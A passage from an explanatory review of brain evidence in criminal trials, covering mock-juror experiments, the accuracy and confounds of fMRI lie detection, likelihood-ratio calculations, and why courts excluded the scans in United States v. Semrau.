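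*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) reviewed the mock-juror experiments, leaving out those on lie detection. In 11 experiments, some volunteers received an expert's neuroscience testimony alone and others received it with brain images. The images did not change verdicts or sentences in any of the 11. Compared with no neuroscience, testimony without images changed the outcome in 3 of 10 experiments, and testimony with images changed it in 5 of 12. All eight changes favoured the defendant.

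An earlier experiment had seemed to show that brain images influence verdicts. In 2008, Gurley and Marcus found that people were less likely to return a guilty verdict when experts showed four scans of a damaged prefrontal cortex. However, those experts also testified that the damage had probably made it hard for the defendant to control his impulses, and the comparison group did not hear this. That testimony might reasonably influence any juror, even without the scans.

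The main exception is a pair of death-penalty experiments by Saks and colleagues, with 825 and 882 people eligible to serve on a capital jury. The experiments varied the defendant's diagnosis, the type of expert evidence, how dangerous he was said to be, and which side offered the evidence. Brain images reduced death sentences for defendants with psychopathy, a disorder marked by a lack of guilt and poor self-control. Images made participants hold defendants with schizophrenia more responsible, while neurological testimony without images reduced death sentences for them. Clinical, genetic and purely verbal brain evidence tended to hurt the side that offered it, while evidence with images helped that side.

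These results would be important if they were reliable, but they may not be. The first experiment showed no effect of images on death sentences, according to Aono and colleagues, so the effect for psychopathy probably comes mostly from the second experiment. With so many combinations of diagnosis, evidence and side, some differences will appear by chance. It is also hard to see why an image would help a defendant with psychopathy but hurt one with schizophrenia.

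There is little newer work. *Hypothetical Courtroom* (Hooper, 2026), a student project presented in April 2026, gave volunteers one of four accounts of a psychopathic defendant's trial. Volunteers whose account included brain imaging thought him less psychopathic than did those given only a verbal description, but the project found no significant effect on how severely they sentenced him. Volunteers also trusted the expert less after learning that the expert had used AI.

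### Less blame or more danger

Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, describe brain evidence as a double-edged sword, because a man whose brain damage weakens his self-control is less to blame for his crime but may also be more likely to repeat it. In their experiment, 330 people read about a man guilty of sexual assault. Some were told that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, and others that neurologists had found a large tumour in the part of his brain that controls impulses. Those told about the tumour recommended a shorter prison term and a longer period of compulsory hospital treatment afterwards.

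Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, gave 181 US state trial judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, in which an offender with psychopathy had beaten a restaurant manager with a gun. Some judges also read testimony from a neurobiologist on the biological causes of psychopathy. According to Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It*, these judges gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, compared with 13.93 years for the others, a reduction of about 8%. Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains* reports that even the lower average was well above the nine years that offenders without psychopathy get on average for the same crime in real courts. The judges still treated psychopathy as a reason for a longer sentence, but the biological testimony made it count for less. The testimony also had more influence on their reasoning when the defence presented it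 than when the prosecution did.

German judges reacted differently in a study described in *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing depends on how one conceives* (Perricone, Baskin-Sommers and Ahn, 2022). Brain evidence did not shorten the average prison sentence, but more judges ordered compulsory hospital treatment, which in Germany can last much longer than a prison term.

Perricone and colleagues suspected the results varied because people had different ideas of what prison is for. They recruited 784 adults online and told most of them about a country that imprisons people for one particular purpose. Everyone read about an assault much like the one in the Aspinwall study and recommended a sentence between 5 and 20 years. They then read testimony that the defendant had a gene variant linked to aggression and an unusually small amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion,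 and recommended a sentence again.

| Purpose of prison | Average sentence before testimony (years) | Average sentence after testimony (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retribution | 13.07 | 12.53 |
| Public safety | 13.15 | 13.98 |
| Rehabilitation | 12.15 | 12.77 |
| None stated | 14.16 | 13.41 |

The same testimony shortened sentences when the purpose was to punish and lengthened them when it was to protect the public or reform the offender. All four changes were statistically significant, but each was less than a year. Every participant read the testimony before recommending a second sentence, so some of the change may come from being asked twice. That would not explain why the changes went in opposite directions.

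LaDuke and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether brain evidence leads to harsher sentences. Some of their 896 volunteers watched a video in which a psychologist described abnormalities in the defendant's brain and concluded that he was at high risk of future violence. These volunteers gave no harsher sentences than those who had only the facts of the case. Deborah Denno reviewed 553 US criminal cases from 1992 to 2012 and found that the prosecution had used brain evidence to argue for a harsher punishment in only 7% of them.

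These changes in sentence are hard to call over-persuasion, because there is no correct sentence to compare them with. Perricone and colleagues argue that in one sense no change is justified, since all behaviour comes from the brain, whether or not an expert has testified about it. They also suggest the opposite, that people normally forget this and that the sentences they gave before hearing the testimony were the mistaken ones. The first argument seems too strong, because a judge who learns that a tumour destroyed a man's self-control learns more than that his behaviour came from his brain.

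### Cross-examination and opposing experts

In the McCabe experiment, cross-examination eliminated the effect of the brain-scan lie test. This is a single result, but it fits research on other scientific evidence. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, ran mock trials in which two experts disagreed and one had much better research behind him. In every version, the lawyers questioned the experts about matters such as their credentials. In half of them, cross-examination also exposed the flaws in the weaker expert's research, and this made individual jurors better at siding with the stronger expert.

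The volunteers then deliberated in groups. Groups were more likely to reach the verdict that the better science supported when the members who already favoured it talked more about the experts' credentials and less about their research. Salerno and colleagues think this is because credentials are easy to understand and persuade people who don't follow the scientific argument.

There is less evidence on opposing experts in brain cases. In an experiment by Greene and Cahill (2012), 208 people decided whether to sentence a man with psychosis to death for killing his cellmate. A prosecution expert testified that he was at either high or low risk of being dangerous in future. When the risk was high, people who heard testimony about his brain damage were 12 times less likely to choose death than those who heard only the diagnosis, as Aono and colleagues report. When the risk was low, the testimony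 about brain damage made no difference. So the prosecution expert's testimony did not cancel the effect of the brain evidence. However, that expert did not dispute the brain damage, and each combination of conditions had only about 35 people, so the figure of 12 is very uncertain.

In the experiments, people judged neuroscience by whether it agreed with their views on abortion or the death penalty. The psychologist Ekaterina Pivovarova notes in The Jury Expert (2014) that none of them heard an opposing expert or a cross-examination, either of which might have reduced the bias.

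### From written summaries to real juries

Most of these volunteers spent a few minutes alone with a short text. One paragraph about a brain scan is a large part of what a juror learns from a two-page text, but scan evidence may be a small part of a two-week trial, which suggests that the experiments exaggerate its effect. But an expert who spends a morning explaining a scan in person may be more persuasive than a paragraph.

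The samples differ as well. Saks and Schweitzer's resembled people eligible for jury service, but McCabe's were students, and Greene and Cahill's were all psychology undergraduates, as Discover points out. Psychology students might be unusually resistant to brain scans, or unusually impressed by the psychological tests that the scans were compared with.

*Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) examines other forensic methods. Online volunteers gave some extra weight to forensic evidence if scientists had tested the method, but this effect disappeared in a realistic trial simulation with people who had served on juries or were eligible to. This is worrying because it suggests that real jurors may be less sensitive than online volunteers to whether a method works. In both settings, the examiner's background and experience had a strong effect, while the sophistication of the technology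 had none.

After deliberating, jurors can also acquit a defendant they believe is guilty. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, a 2025 study of models of human bones, four small mock juries discussed a case, and two reached not guilty verdicts. In one of those two, the three members whose views were recorded all thought the defendant was guilty but felt the evidence was not enough to convict her. A scan that makes jurors more suspicious may therefore change fewer verdicts than an experiment with individual jurors would suggest.

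### The fear that lie tests overwhelm jurors

Judges have long feared that jurors will let a scientific-looking lie test decide the whole case, and Supreme Court justices have expressed this fear about polygraphs. The McCabe experiment gives the fear some support for fMRI evidence that nobody challenges, but in the same experiment polygraph evidence made almost no difference to verdicts.

Robert Galatzer-Levy, a psychiatrist, argues in The Jury Expert that lawyers and mental health professionals are themselves impressed by neuroscience and assume that juries will be too. He points to three Supreme Court cases on sentencing juveniles, in which the parties and their supporters filed long briefs about adolescent brains. The Court made little use of the briefs, and Justice Kennedy remarked that the science agreed with "what every parent knows".

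If a few questions from a lawyer can bring verdicts back to where they would have been without the scan, Rule 403 is a weak reason for excluding it. McCabe and his colleagues concluded more modestly that juries should at least hear about the limits of fMRI evidence. But the result also raises the question of why a court should admit the scan at all. If jurors ignore a test once they understand it, the test has taken up time without helping them, and if it was informative, they were wrong to ignore it.

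Cross-examination protects a defendant only if his lawyer knows what to ask. In the McCabe experiment, the scan was evidence against the defendant, and a defence lawyer who cannot afford an expert might not be able to expose the weaknesses of such a scan. When the defence offers a scan to clear someone, as in the cases that reached US courts, a prosecutor has to challenge it, and prosecutors can usually find an expert more easily.

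## What brain-scan lie detection measured, and how often it was wrong

Whether jurors trust a brain-scan lie test too much depends on how often the test is right. Researchers have measured this almost entirely in laboratories, with healthy volunteers who lied because an experimenter told them to. There, the tests usually identified the lie 70% to 90% of the time. But they relied on brain activity that also appears when people remember something, pay attention or act selfishly. In one study, the test wrongly classified most volunteers who had nothing to hide as liars.

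### A mock theft in the scanner

*Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception* (Kozel, Laken and colleagues, 2009) used a design typical of the field. The volunteers were healthy adults aged 18 to 50. A researcher told each of them to "steal" either a ring or a watch from a drawer and put it in a locker. After practising on a computer, the volunteer spent 16 minutes in the scanner answering yes-or-no questions. Some questions were about the ring and some about the watch, and the volunteer had to deny taking either, so one set of denials was true and the other false. Neutral questions with obvious answers served as a baseline. The researchers offered an extra $50 to anyone whose lies a second researcher failed to spot, though they eventually paid everyone.

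Software then compared the scanner's signal during the ring questions with the signal during the neutral ones, and did the same for the watch questions. It counted the voxels that were significantly more active than during the neutral questions, but only in three regions, which the team had chosen because lies had activated them in an earlier group of volunteers. If the ring questions activated, say, 140 voxels and the watch questions 90, the test classified the volunteer as lying about the ring.

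The test was right for 25 of 29 people, or 86%, while guessing would be right half the time. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 96%. Two researchers ran the analysis separately and agreed on every volunteer, so the result did not depend on one person's reading of the images.

This task is easier than the one a court would set. In the essay collection *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* (Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues, 2009), the MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher points out that the researchers knew in advance that one of the two sets of answers was false. Their test had to identify which one. A court would want to know whether the person had lied at all, and a test that always picks one of two objects can never show that someone told the truth about both.

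### Accuracy in the main studies

The same team had been right for 93% of the group whose data they used to build the method, and for 90% (28 of 31) of a new group. In a later study the ring-and-watch test did worse, identifying the lie in 25 of 36 people (69%, although the team elsewhere gives 71%). They suggested this was because the volunteers were tired from an earlier test, had no money at stake, and answered fewer questions.

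The other test in that later study, *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (Kozel, Johnson and colleagues, 2009), was closer to a real investigation. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to damage and steal CDs that held incriminating video footage. The rest did not, and everyone denied the sabotage. The researchers then scored only people whose lies the ring-and-watch test had already detected. The scan flagged all nine saboteurs in that group, but also 10 of the 15 innocent volunteers.

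Daniel Langleben and colleagues used playing cards instead of a theft. Volunteers received two cards and $20, and could keep the money if they managed to hide one of the cards. Kanwisher reports that the test classified 76% of single answers correctly, missing 31% of the lies and flagging 16% of the true answers as lies. A machine-learning reanalysis of the same scans reached 89% accuracy.

In a 2014 review, Martha Farah and colleagues combined 23 studies and found that most had reported only averages for whole groups. Among the minority that tried to classify individuals, accuracy ranged from 69% to 100%. Wagner and colleagues draw on this review in their brief and conclude that few studies have reported how many lies a test misses and how many truths it mistakes for lies.

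Researchers rarely compared the scans directly with the polygraph, but *Polygraphy vs fMRI in lie detection* (2016) describes one experiment that did. Each volunteer wrote down a number and concealed it, and three experts in each method tried to identify it from the recordings. The fMRI experts were 24% more likely than the polygraph experts to get it right. This is a relative difference, so it could mean 62% against 50%. In 17 cases, two of the three experts in each method agreed on a number, and they were always right. That is a small sample, and the experts did not reach such agreement for every volunteer.

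Some of these researchers also had a financial interest in the test. Steven Laken, who worked on the Kozel studies, ran Cephos, a company that sold it, and Kozel was an inventor on a patent application that Cephos had licensed. The researchers disclosed this and said it had not affected their work. Kanwisher wanted laboratories without a financial interest to repeat such studies before anyone considered using the method in practice.

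### Reverse inference and its confounds

All these tests rely on reverse inference, meaning that they infer lying from brain activity. Such an inference is stronger the more rarely the activity occurs for other reasons. Kanwisher judged from a single person's scan whether that person was imagining a face or a place, and was right in over 80% of trials, because one region responds mainly to faces and another mainly to places. Researchers have found no comparable region for lying. The frontal and parietal areas that are more active during lies have many other uses, and Farah's review found no area that was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

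A confound is a difference between the lies and the truths in an experiment other than the lying itself. In the card experiment, the volunteers truthfully answered "yes" in only 24 of 432 trials and pressed "no" in nearly all the others. Kanwisher argues that they were in effect watching for one rare card, so the scanner was probably detecting the moment they spotted it. If so, the 76% and 89% figures are evidence that a scan can detect a rare event, but not that it can detect lying.

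Memory and attention are hard to separate from lying. Someone who has just stolen a ring remembers it better than the watch left in the drawer, and notices it more when a question mentions it. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Jonathan Hakun's team in which volunteers' brains responded to the item they were supposed to lie about even when they weren't lying. This casts doubt on earlier studies with similar designs, including the mock thefts.

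Telling the truth can take effort, though *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* explains that many researchers assume the truth comes naturally and a liar has to suppress it. In a 2009 experiment by Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton, people predicted coin flips, sometimes privately, and then reported whether they had been right. Those who claimed an implausible number of wins were probably cheating. Frontal areas were more active when these people chose to lie, and even more active when they passed up the chance to lie and admitted a loss. A test that treats frontal activity as a sign of lying could therefore flag a dishonest person who is telling the truth.

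The scan also responds to what a person believes, even when the belief is false. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which the brain reacted similarly to faces people recognised and faces they wrongly thought they had seen before. So a witness who sincerely misremembers an event might pass even a perfect lie test.

### Selfishness without lying

In the clearest test of confounds so far, Lee, Niu and colleagues scanned 33 people who played two games for money (*Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, 2024). In each round, the player saw two ways to split a sum with a partner, such as $10 for the player and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner had to choose one without seeing them, and the player sent a message recommending one. In the deception game, the message made a factual claim, such as that option A would earn the partner more than option B. In the control game,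 the player could only say which option they wanted the partner to choose. Players could therefore act selfishly without lying in the control game, but had to lie to do so in the deception game.

The researchers trained a program on the scans from the deception game. Given two averaged images of a new person's brain, one from lying and one from telling the truth, it told them apart 78.8% of the time. When it instead compared a single lie with a single truthful choice, each picked at random, it ranked the lie as more deceptive only 56.6% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

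Lee and colleagues then ran the same program on the control game, where nobody could lie. It separated selfish choices from generous ones with 69.7% accuracy, which was not significantly different from its performance on lies. When they mixed lies with honest selfish choices, the program could not distinguish them. They compare the program to a pregnancy test, which can mislead because it measures a hormone that some cancers also raise.

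The team also developed a way to train the program to predict lies while performing no better than chance on selfishness. It still detected lies in the deception game at 56.0% and distinguished lies from honest selfish choices at 53.3%, so some brain activity does seem to be specific to lying, or at least not explained by selfishness. But a program that ranks a lie above a selfish truth 53 times in 100 is useless as a lie detector. The method also removes only the confounds in the control game, so it would not remove others, such as the fear of going to prison.

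Other recent work examines why people lie rather than whether they are lying. Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, studied lies that benefit both the liar and the other person. They estimated how selfish the motive was by comparing activity in a frontal region during these lies with its activity during purely selfish and purely altruistic ones. If lies told for different motives look different in the brain, a detector trained on one kind may miss another. *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing to tell a lie* (Setionago, 2026) reports a *NeuroImage* study which found that people make a distinct mental effort when they anticipate lying, before they speak. This might help explain how lies come about, but mental effort also makes the older tests hard to interpret.

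### From group averages to one person

A lie detector has to work on individuals, but a single person's scan is noisy, so researchers usually average the scans of a group. In the same collection as Kanwisher's essay, the neurologist Marcus Raichle writes that averaging is powerful for finding what people's brains have in common, but that it hides differences between individuals.

Suppose that lying raises the signal in some region by 1 unit on average, and that the change varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 2 units. A study of 100 people would detect the average increase with great confidence, because the increase would be five times its standard error. Yet for about 31 of those 100 people the signal would fall when they lied, so a test based on the region would be wrong about them.

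Of the ten fMRI lie-detection studies that Kanwisher listed in January 2007, seven analysed people only as groups, and two of the other three used the same scans. Even a result for one person may be too broad, since a court usually cares about particular statements. Laken agreed in the *Semrau* case that his test could show only whether the defendant had been truthful overall, and that the defendant might have lied on some of the important questions.

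### Small stakes and instructed lies

Kanwisher calls the false answers in these experiments "instructed falsehoods", because the volunteers are told to give them. A volunteer who fails to fool the researchers loses $20 or $50, while a defendant may face years in prison. Kanwisher expects a suspect to be extremely anxious whether or not he is guilty. An innocent person's fear might then be mistaken for the effort of lying.

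High stakes could also make lies harder to detect. The psychologist Elizabeth Phelps, another contributor to the collection, notes that guilty suspects have time to invent and rehearse a false alibi. A rehearsed story may take little effort to repeat. Innocent suspects also repeatedly go over events, and strong emotion changes activity in some of the brain areas that memory tests rely on. So it is hard to predict whether tests outside the laboratory would make more mistakes about the guilty or the innocent, and nobody has measured this.

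Measuring the scans' accuracy in real criminal cases would be difficult. Kanwisher says researchers would need people accused of serious crimes, some guilty and some innocent, who believed the scan could affect their cases and were willing to cooperate. The researchers would also have to know who was guilty. Laken raised the same problem when he testified, asking "what is the real world baseline truth". He knew of no study of people accused of real crimes.

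### When people try to defeat the test

The $50 reward gave volunteers a reason to beat the test, but most experiments did not teach them how. Giorgio Ganis and his colleagues taught volunteers a covert technique for disrupting the test, which an examiner might not notice. *Lying in the scanner* (2011) reports that they detected deception in individual volunteers with 100% accuracy when the volunteers cooperated and 33% accuracy when they used the technique. Wagner and colleagues also describe a 2015 study in which people managed to hide that they remembered a face, or to feign remembering one. They note that very little research exists on such methods, so 33% may not be typical. The result does show that perfect accuracy among cooperative volunteers does not guarantee accuracy among people with a reason to cheat.

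### Sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios

A test's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it does on liars and truth-tellers separately. The mock-sabotage test flagged all 9 liars (100% sensitivity) but cleared only 5 of the 15 truth-tellers (33% specificity). Its overall accuracy was 58% (14 of 24), but it would have been higher if the researchers had scanned more liars and fewer truth-tellers.

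The likelihood ratio of each result follows from these two rates:

- For a "deceptive" result, as evidence of lying: sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- For a "not deceptive" result, as evidence of honesty: specificity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)

After a test, the odds that a suspect is lying are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. In the mock-sabotage study, the likelihood ratio of a "deceptive" result was 1 ÷ 0.67, or 1.5. If a suspect seemed equally likely to be lying or honest before the test, a "deceptive" result should raise the odds of lying to 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance.

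The table applies the formulas to three sets of figures. The polygraph figures come from a review for the US Department of Defense that Langleben and Moriarty cite. The experiments differed too much to rank the methods fairly, and the card experiment had the rare-card problem.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of "deceptive" | Likelihood ratio of "not deceptive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
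| fMRI, playing cards | 69% | 84% | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| fMRI, mock sabotage | 100% | 33% | 1.5 | No liar passed |
| Polygraph | 59% | 92% | 7.4 | 2.2 |

A US Justice Department summary says the Kozel study suggests the mock-sabotage test would be helpful in "ruling out" a suspect but not in "ruling in" one. The evidence for ruling out suspects comes from nine saboteurs, none of whom passed. A test that catches only two liars in three would still catch all nine about one time in 40. If that were the true rate, one liar in three would pass, the same as the share of innocent people who passed in the study, so a pass would not help tell the two groups apart.

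Countermeasures make a pass even weaker evidence of honesty. If a test catches only 33% of the liars who try to defeat it, an honest person is at most 1.5 times as likely to pass as one of those liars, even if the test never flags anyone honest.

The likelihood ratio has to be combined with the base rate, the share of tested people who are lying. In an example from Farah's review, 101 people take the mock-sabotage test and one of them is lying. The test flags the liar and 67 of the honest people, so a flagged person has less than a 1.5% chance of being the liar. A company that screened its whole staff to find one thief would be in this position. A flagged suspect whom the police already had good reason to doubt would be much more likely to be lying, because the odds before the test would be much higher.

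### The 6% figure in the *Semrau* case

Lorne Semrau, the defendant in the fraud case, hoped to use Laken's scans to show that he had honestly believed his billing was proper. Judge Jane Stranch (2012), in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, records that the first scan came out "not deceptive" and that the second, on different charges, came out "deceptive", then "not deceptive" when repeated. Laken attributed the "deceptive" result partly to fatigue and argued that such a result meant little because the test had "a huge false positive problem".

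He testified that the test misclassified truth-tellers as liars 60% to 70% of the time, which fits the mock-sabotage study. He also said it correctly identified truth-tellers only 6% of the time in one 2009 study, so it would label about 19 of every 20 honest people as liars. Stranch does not name that study.

If the 6% figure is right and the test flags every liar, then among 100 liars and 100 honest people it would flag all the liars and 94 of the honest people. A flagged person would have about a 52% chance of being a liar (100 in 194), compared with 50% before the test. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06 (1 ÷ 0.94). On these figures, Laken was right to discount the "deceptive" result.

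Laken's report described the last "not deceptive" result as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". If the test really flags every liar, only honest people can pass it. But if honest people pass only 6% of the time, even a few liars getting through would make a pass less reliable, as the next table shows for a group that is half liars and half honest.

| Share of liars the test flags | Liars who pass, per 100 | Honest people who pass, per 100 | Chance that someone who passes is honest |
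| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 6 | 86% |
| 97% | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| 94% | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 38% |

Only 6% of honest people pass the test, so a pass is evidence of honesty only if the test catches more than 94% of liars. If it catches fewer, liars pass more often than honest people do, and a pass would count against the defendant. This would be true even if the test caught 90% of liars, which would usually be considered good.

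The 6% figure also fits poorly with Semrau's own results. An honest person with a 6% chance of passing each scan would pass at least two out of three only about 1% of the time, assuming the scans are independent. Semrau could have been that lucky, but more likely the 6% did not apply to his scans, which would weaken the reason for ignoring the "deceptive" result.

Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified at the hearing, disputed all of these rates. He said Laken had based them "on almost no data" and that they did not apply to the real world or to Semrau's scans. The calculations above rely on Laken's figures, so they do not establish how accurate the test was.

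Imrey also objected to how Laken interpreted the 6%. Laken's report said that a positive result in a person who reports telling the truth "is only accurate 6 percent of the time", which Imrey took as a claim that someone who fails the test has a 6% chance of being a liar. He called this "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect". The 6% is the share of truth-tellers who pass, not the share of people who fail who are lying. In the group of 100 liars and 100 honest people, 94 of the 194 who fail are truthful, or 48%. That share would be 94% only if there were about 17 honest people for every liar, and a court cannot determine that ratio from the scan.

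Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy because it usually makes a defendant look guiltier than the evidence warrants. Here it helped the defence by making a failed test look like near-proof of honesty, when the test should have barely changed the odds.

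## Why courts refused brain-scan lie detection

The three best-known US rulings on brain-scan lie tests all excluded the scans, but for different reasons. A New York judge held that jurors decide whether a witness is truthful and need no expert to help them. A Maryland judge found that neuroscientists disagreed about the method. In *Semrau*, a federal appeals court objected to the unknown error rates, the way the company had tested the defendant, and the effect the result might have on a jury. Better scans would answer only some of these objections.

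### General acceptance

The oldest test that US judges apply to scientific evidence comes from a lie-detection case. In 1923 a criminal defendant named Frye wanted an expert to testify about a "deception test" that tracked his blood pressure. Robert Miller, a New York judge, retold the case in his ruling on an fMRI test, Miller (2010), *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P.* The theory in 1923 was that "truth is spontaneous, and comes without conscious effort", while lying takes an effort that raises the blood pressure. About 90 years later, Joel Huizenga, whose company scanned the Maryland defendant Gary Smith, gave the same rationale for fMRI, saying "Deliberately lying is hard work" in VICE's *Lie Detector Brain Scans Could Be the Future of Murder Trials*.

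The court rejected Frye's expert because physiologists and psychologists did not yet recognise the method. It said a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" (quoted in Wagenheim, 2012, *The Disparate Treatment of Neuroscience Expert Testimony*). Under this test, a judge decides whether the relevant scientists think a method works, rather than whether it does. That suits judges without scientific training, but it excludes a good method until most of the field accepts it. The result can also depend on which scientists the judge counts as the field, because the researchers who develop a lie test are more likely to accept it than neuroscientists in general.

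Only eight federal and five state cases cited *Frye* in the first 25 years after the ruling, and the earliest of these mostly concerned lie detectors, according to the Maryland Appellate Blog's *The End of Frye-Reed* (2017). Maryland adopted the *Frye* test in 1978 and kept it until 2020, as *Appellate Review of Daubert Rulings* (2025) recounts, so it governed the Smith case. New York judges still use it. In *Lee v Troge* (Rosa, 2022), for example, the judge held a *Frye* hearing over two days.

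### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Federal courts stopped using *Frye* in 1993, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced it. Under Rule 702, a qualified expert may testify if the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The judge acts as a gatekeeper and normally considers four factors:

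- whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has
- whether researchers have published it after peer review
- its known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards for carrying it out
- how widely scientists in the field accept it

General acceptance, the only test under *Frye*, is now one of several factors, and judges may weigh them differently in different cases. Langleben and Moriarty think the known error rate matters most, because scientists and lawyers both care about it.

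The side offering the evidence has to show that the evidence probably meets these requirements. But Tu Pham, the magistrate judge who first considered Semrau's scans, wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) that rejection is the exception. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court said the usual answer to "shaky but admissible evidence" is cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions to the jury.

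### Rule 403 and the "aura of infallibility"

Even if evidence passes Rule 702, a judge may exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger that it will mislead or confuse the jury, or unfairly prejudice one side, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, the rule favours admission. But courts have often found that lie tests fail it, because they expect jurors to give the results too much weight.

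The best-known statement of that worry concerns the polygraph. A US military rule bans polygraph evidence from courts-martial, and in Thomas (1998), *United States v. Scheffer*, the Supreme Court held that the ban did not violate an accused person's right to present a defence. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the "aura of infallibility" around polygraph evidence can lead jurors "to abandon their duty to assess credibility and guilt". Only three of the other eight justices joined that part of his opinion, so it lacked a majority. Pham pointed this out when he cited the same pages, but the appeals court in *Semrau* quoted the remark without mentioning that it lacked a majority.

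Thomas predicted that the polygraph would dazzle jurors, but the mock jurors in the McCabe experiment largely ignored it. His other argument does not depend on that prediction. He wrote that a DNA expert tells jurors something they could not have known, whereas a polygraph expert only adds another opinion on whether a witness is truthful.

### *United States v. Semrau*: the scans

Lorne Semrau had a doctorate in clinical psychology and owned two companies that sent psychiatrists to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. The psychiatrists circled a billing code for each visit, and prosecutors said Semrau had told his staff to bill for a more expensive code. In July 2003 Medicare cut its payment for the circled code in Mississippi from $37 to $23. Twenty days later one of his companies began billing there under a code that paid $45. Prosecutors also accused him of charging separately for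 tests of patients' involuntary movements that should have been part of a routine monthly visit.

He argued that the codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from the insurer's telephone line. The case therefore depended largely on what he had believed, and he had little evidence of that besides his own word. In late 2009 his lawyer contacted Steven Laken of Cephos, who agreed to scan him and testify for free. Laken acknowledged that Cephos could profit if courts began to admit such tests.

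Laken and the lawyer together wrote the questions about the case, such as "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" Laken added 20 neutral questions, such as whether Semrau liked to swim, and 20 more to fill time. In the scanner, Semrau saw instructions on a display to lie or tell the truth in answer to each question about the case. Nobody told the prosecutors about the test, so they could not suggest questions or watch.

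| Scan | Date and time | Subject | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 December 2009, about 6 a.m. | Billing codes | "Not deceptive" |
| 2 | 30 December 2009, after a short break | Movement tests | "Being deceptive" |
| 3 | 12 January 2010, about 7 p.m. | Movement tests, with shorter questions | "Not deceptive" |

After the second scan, Semrau complained that he was very tired and had struggled to read the questions. Laken blamed the "deceptive" result on fatigue and false alarms, and recommended a third scan.

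Pham heard two days of testimony in Memphis in May 2010 from Laken and two experts for the government, the neurologist Marcus Raichle and the statistician Peter Imrey. He recommended excluding the scans, and the district court agreed. After a 12-day trial, the jury acquitted Semrau of every charge about the movement tests, where the scans had given conflicting results. It convicted him of three counts of billing fraud, although the one scan on that subject had cleared him. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to repay $245,435. The jury never saw the scans, and its verdicts cannot show which scans were right.

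### The grounds under Rule 702

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, upheld the exclusion in September 2012. Stranch, who wrote the opinion, knew of no earlier ruling on fMRI lie detection in a criminal case anywhere in the country. She accepted two points in Semrau's favour, that researchers could test the theory in the laboratory and that they had published some of their results after peer review. The remaining considerations under Rule 702 went against him:

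1. **Error rates.** Nobody knew how often the test was wrong outside the laboratory, and Imrey disputed even the laboratory figures.
2. **Testability.** It was doubtful whether anyone could find out, since in a case like this only the defendant knows whether he is lying.
3. **Standards.** There were none for real-life use. Pham added that Laken appeared to have broken his own protocol by scanning Semrau again.
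4. **General acceptance.** Neuroscientists had not accepted the test for real-life use.
5. **Kind of lie.** No research covered conduct that had gone on for a long time, several years before the scan, by someone who faced prison if the examiner did not believe him.
6. **Age.** Semrau was 63, and the people in Laken's studies were 18 to 50. Laken had assumed that age made no difference but conceded that the effect at 63 was unknown.
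7. **The third scan.** None of the studies that Laken cited had retested people after a "deceptive" result.
8. **Help to the jury.** Jurors without scientific training could not easily settle disputes about how much these differences mattered, so the testimony would probably confuse them.

The strongest evidence against Laken on general acceptance came from his own collaborators. Three of them, Andrew Kozel, Mark George and Kevin Johnson, gave Pham sworn statements supporting the test, and Kozel and George were scientific advisers to Cephos. Yet in 2008 the three had written that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection". They had also counted only 13 studies of the method, the largest with 31 people. Pham gave the statements little weight, partly because the government could not question the three about them.

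Stranch found Laken's reason for the third scan especially troubling. If a "deceptive" result means little because the test flags so many honest people, an examiner could keep testing anyone until a "not deceptive" result turned up. Suppose half of honest people and a tenth of liars pass any one scan, which makes an honest person five times as likely as a liar to pass it. If the examiner allows up to ten scans and stops at the first pass, and the results are independent, almost all honest people eventually pass, but so do about 65% of liars. Honest people are then only about 1.5 times as likely as liars to pass, and someone who saw only the last scan would not know that.

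The lack of a known error rate cannot have been decisive by itself. Pham cited a 2009 appeals ruling that accepted fingerprint analysis based on a reported error rate of one in 11 million, although the real-life rate was unknown. Soon after *Daubert*, the Sixth Circuit also admitted DNA evidence in *United States v. Bonds*, even though it counted the error rate against that evidence. Semrau relied on *Bonds*, in which the court quoted the maxim that "every useful new development must have its first day in court". But DNA and fingerprint examiners had far more scientific or professional support than Laken.

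### The grounds under Rule 403

The appeals court held that the scans would have been inadmissible under Rule 403 even if they had passed Rule 702, and upheld the reasons that Pham had given:

1. **No notice to the prosecution.** Semrau risked nothing by taking the test, because his side would never have released a bad result.
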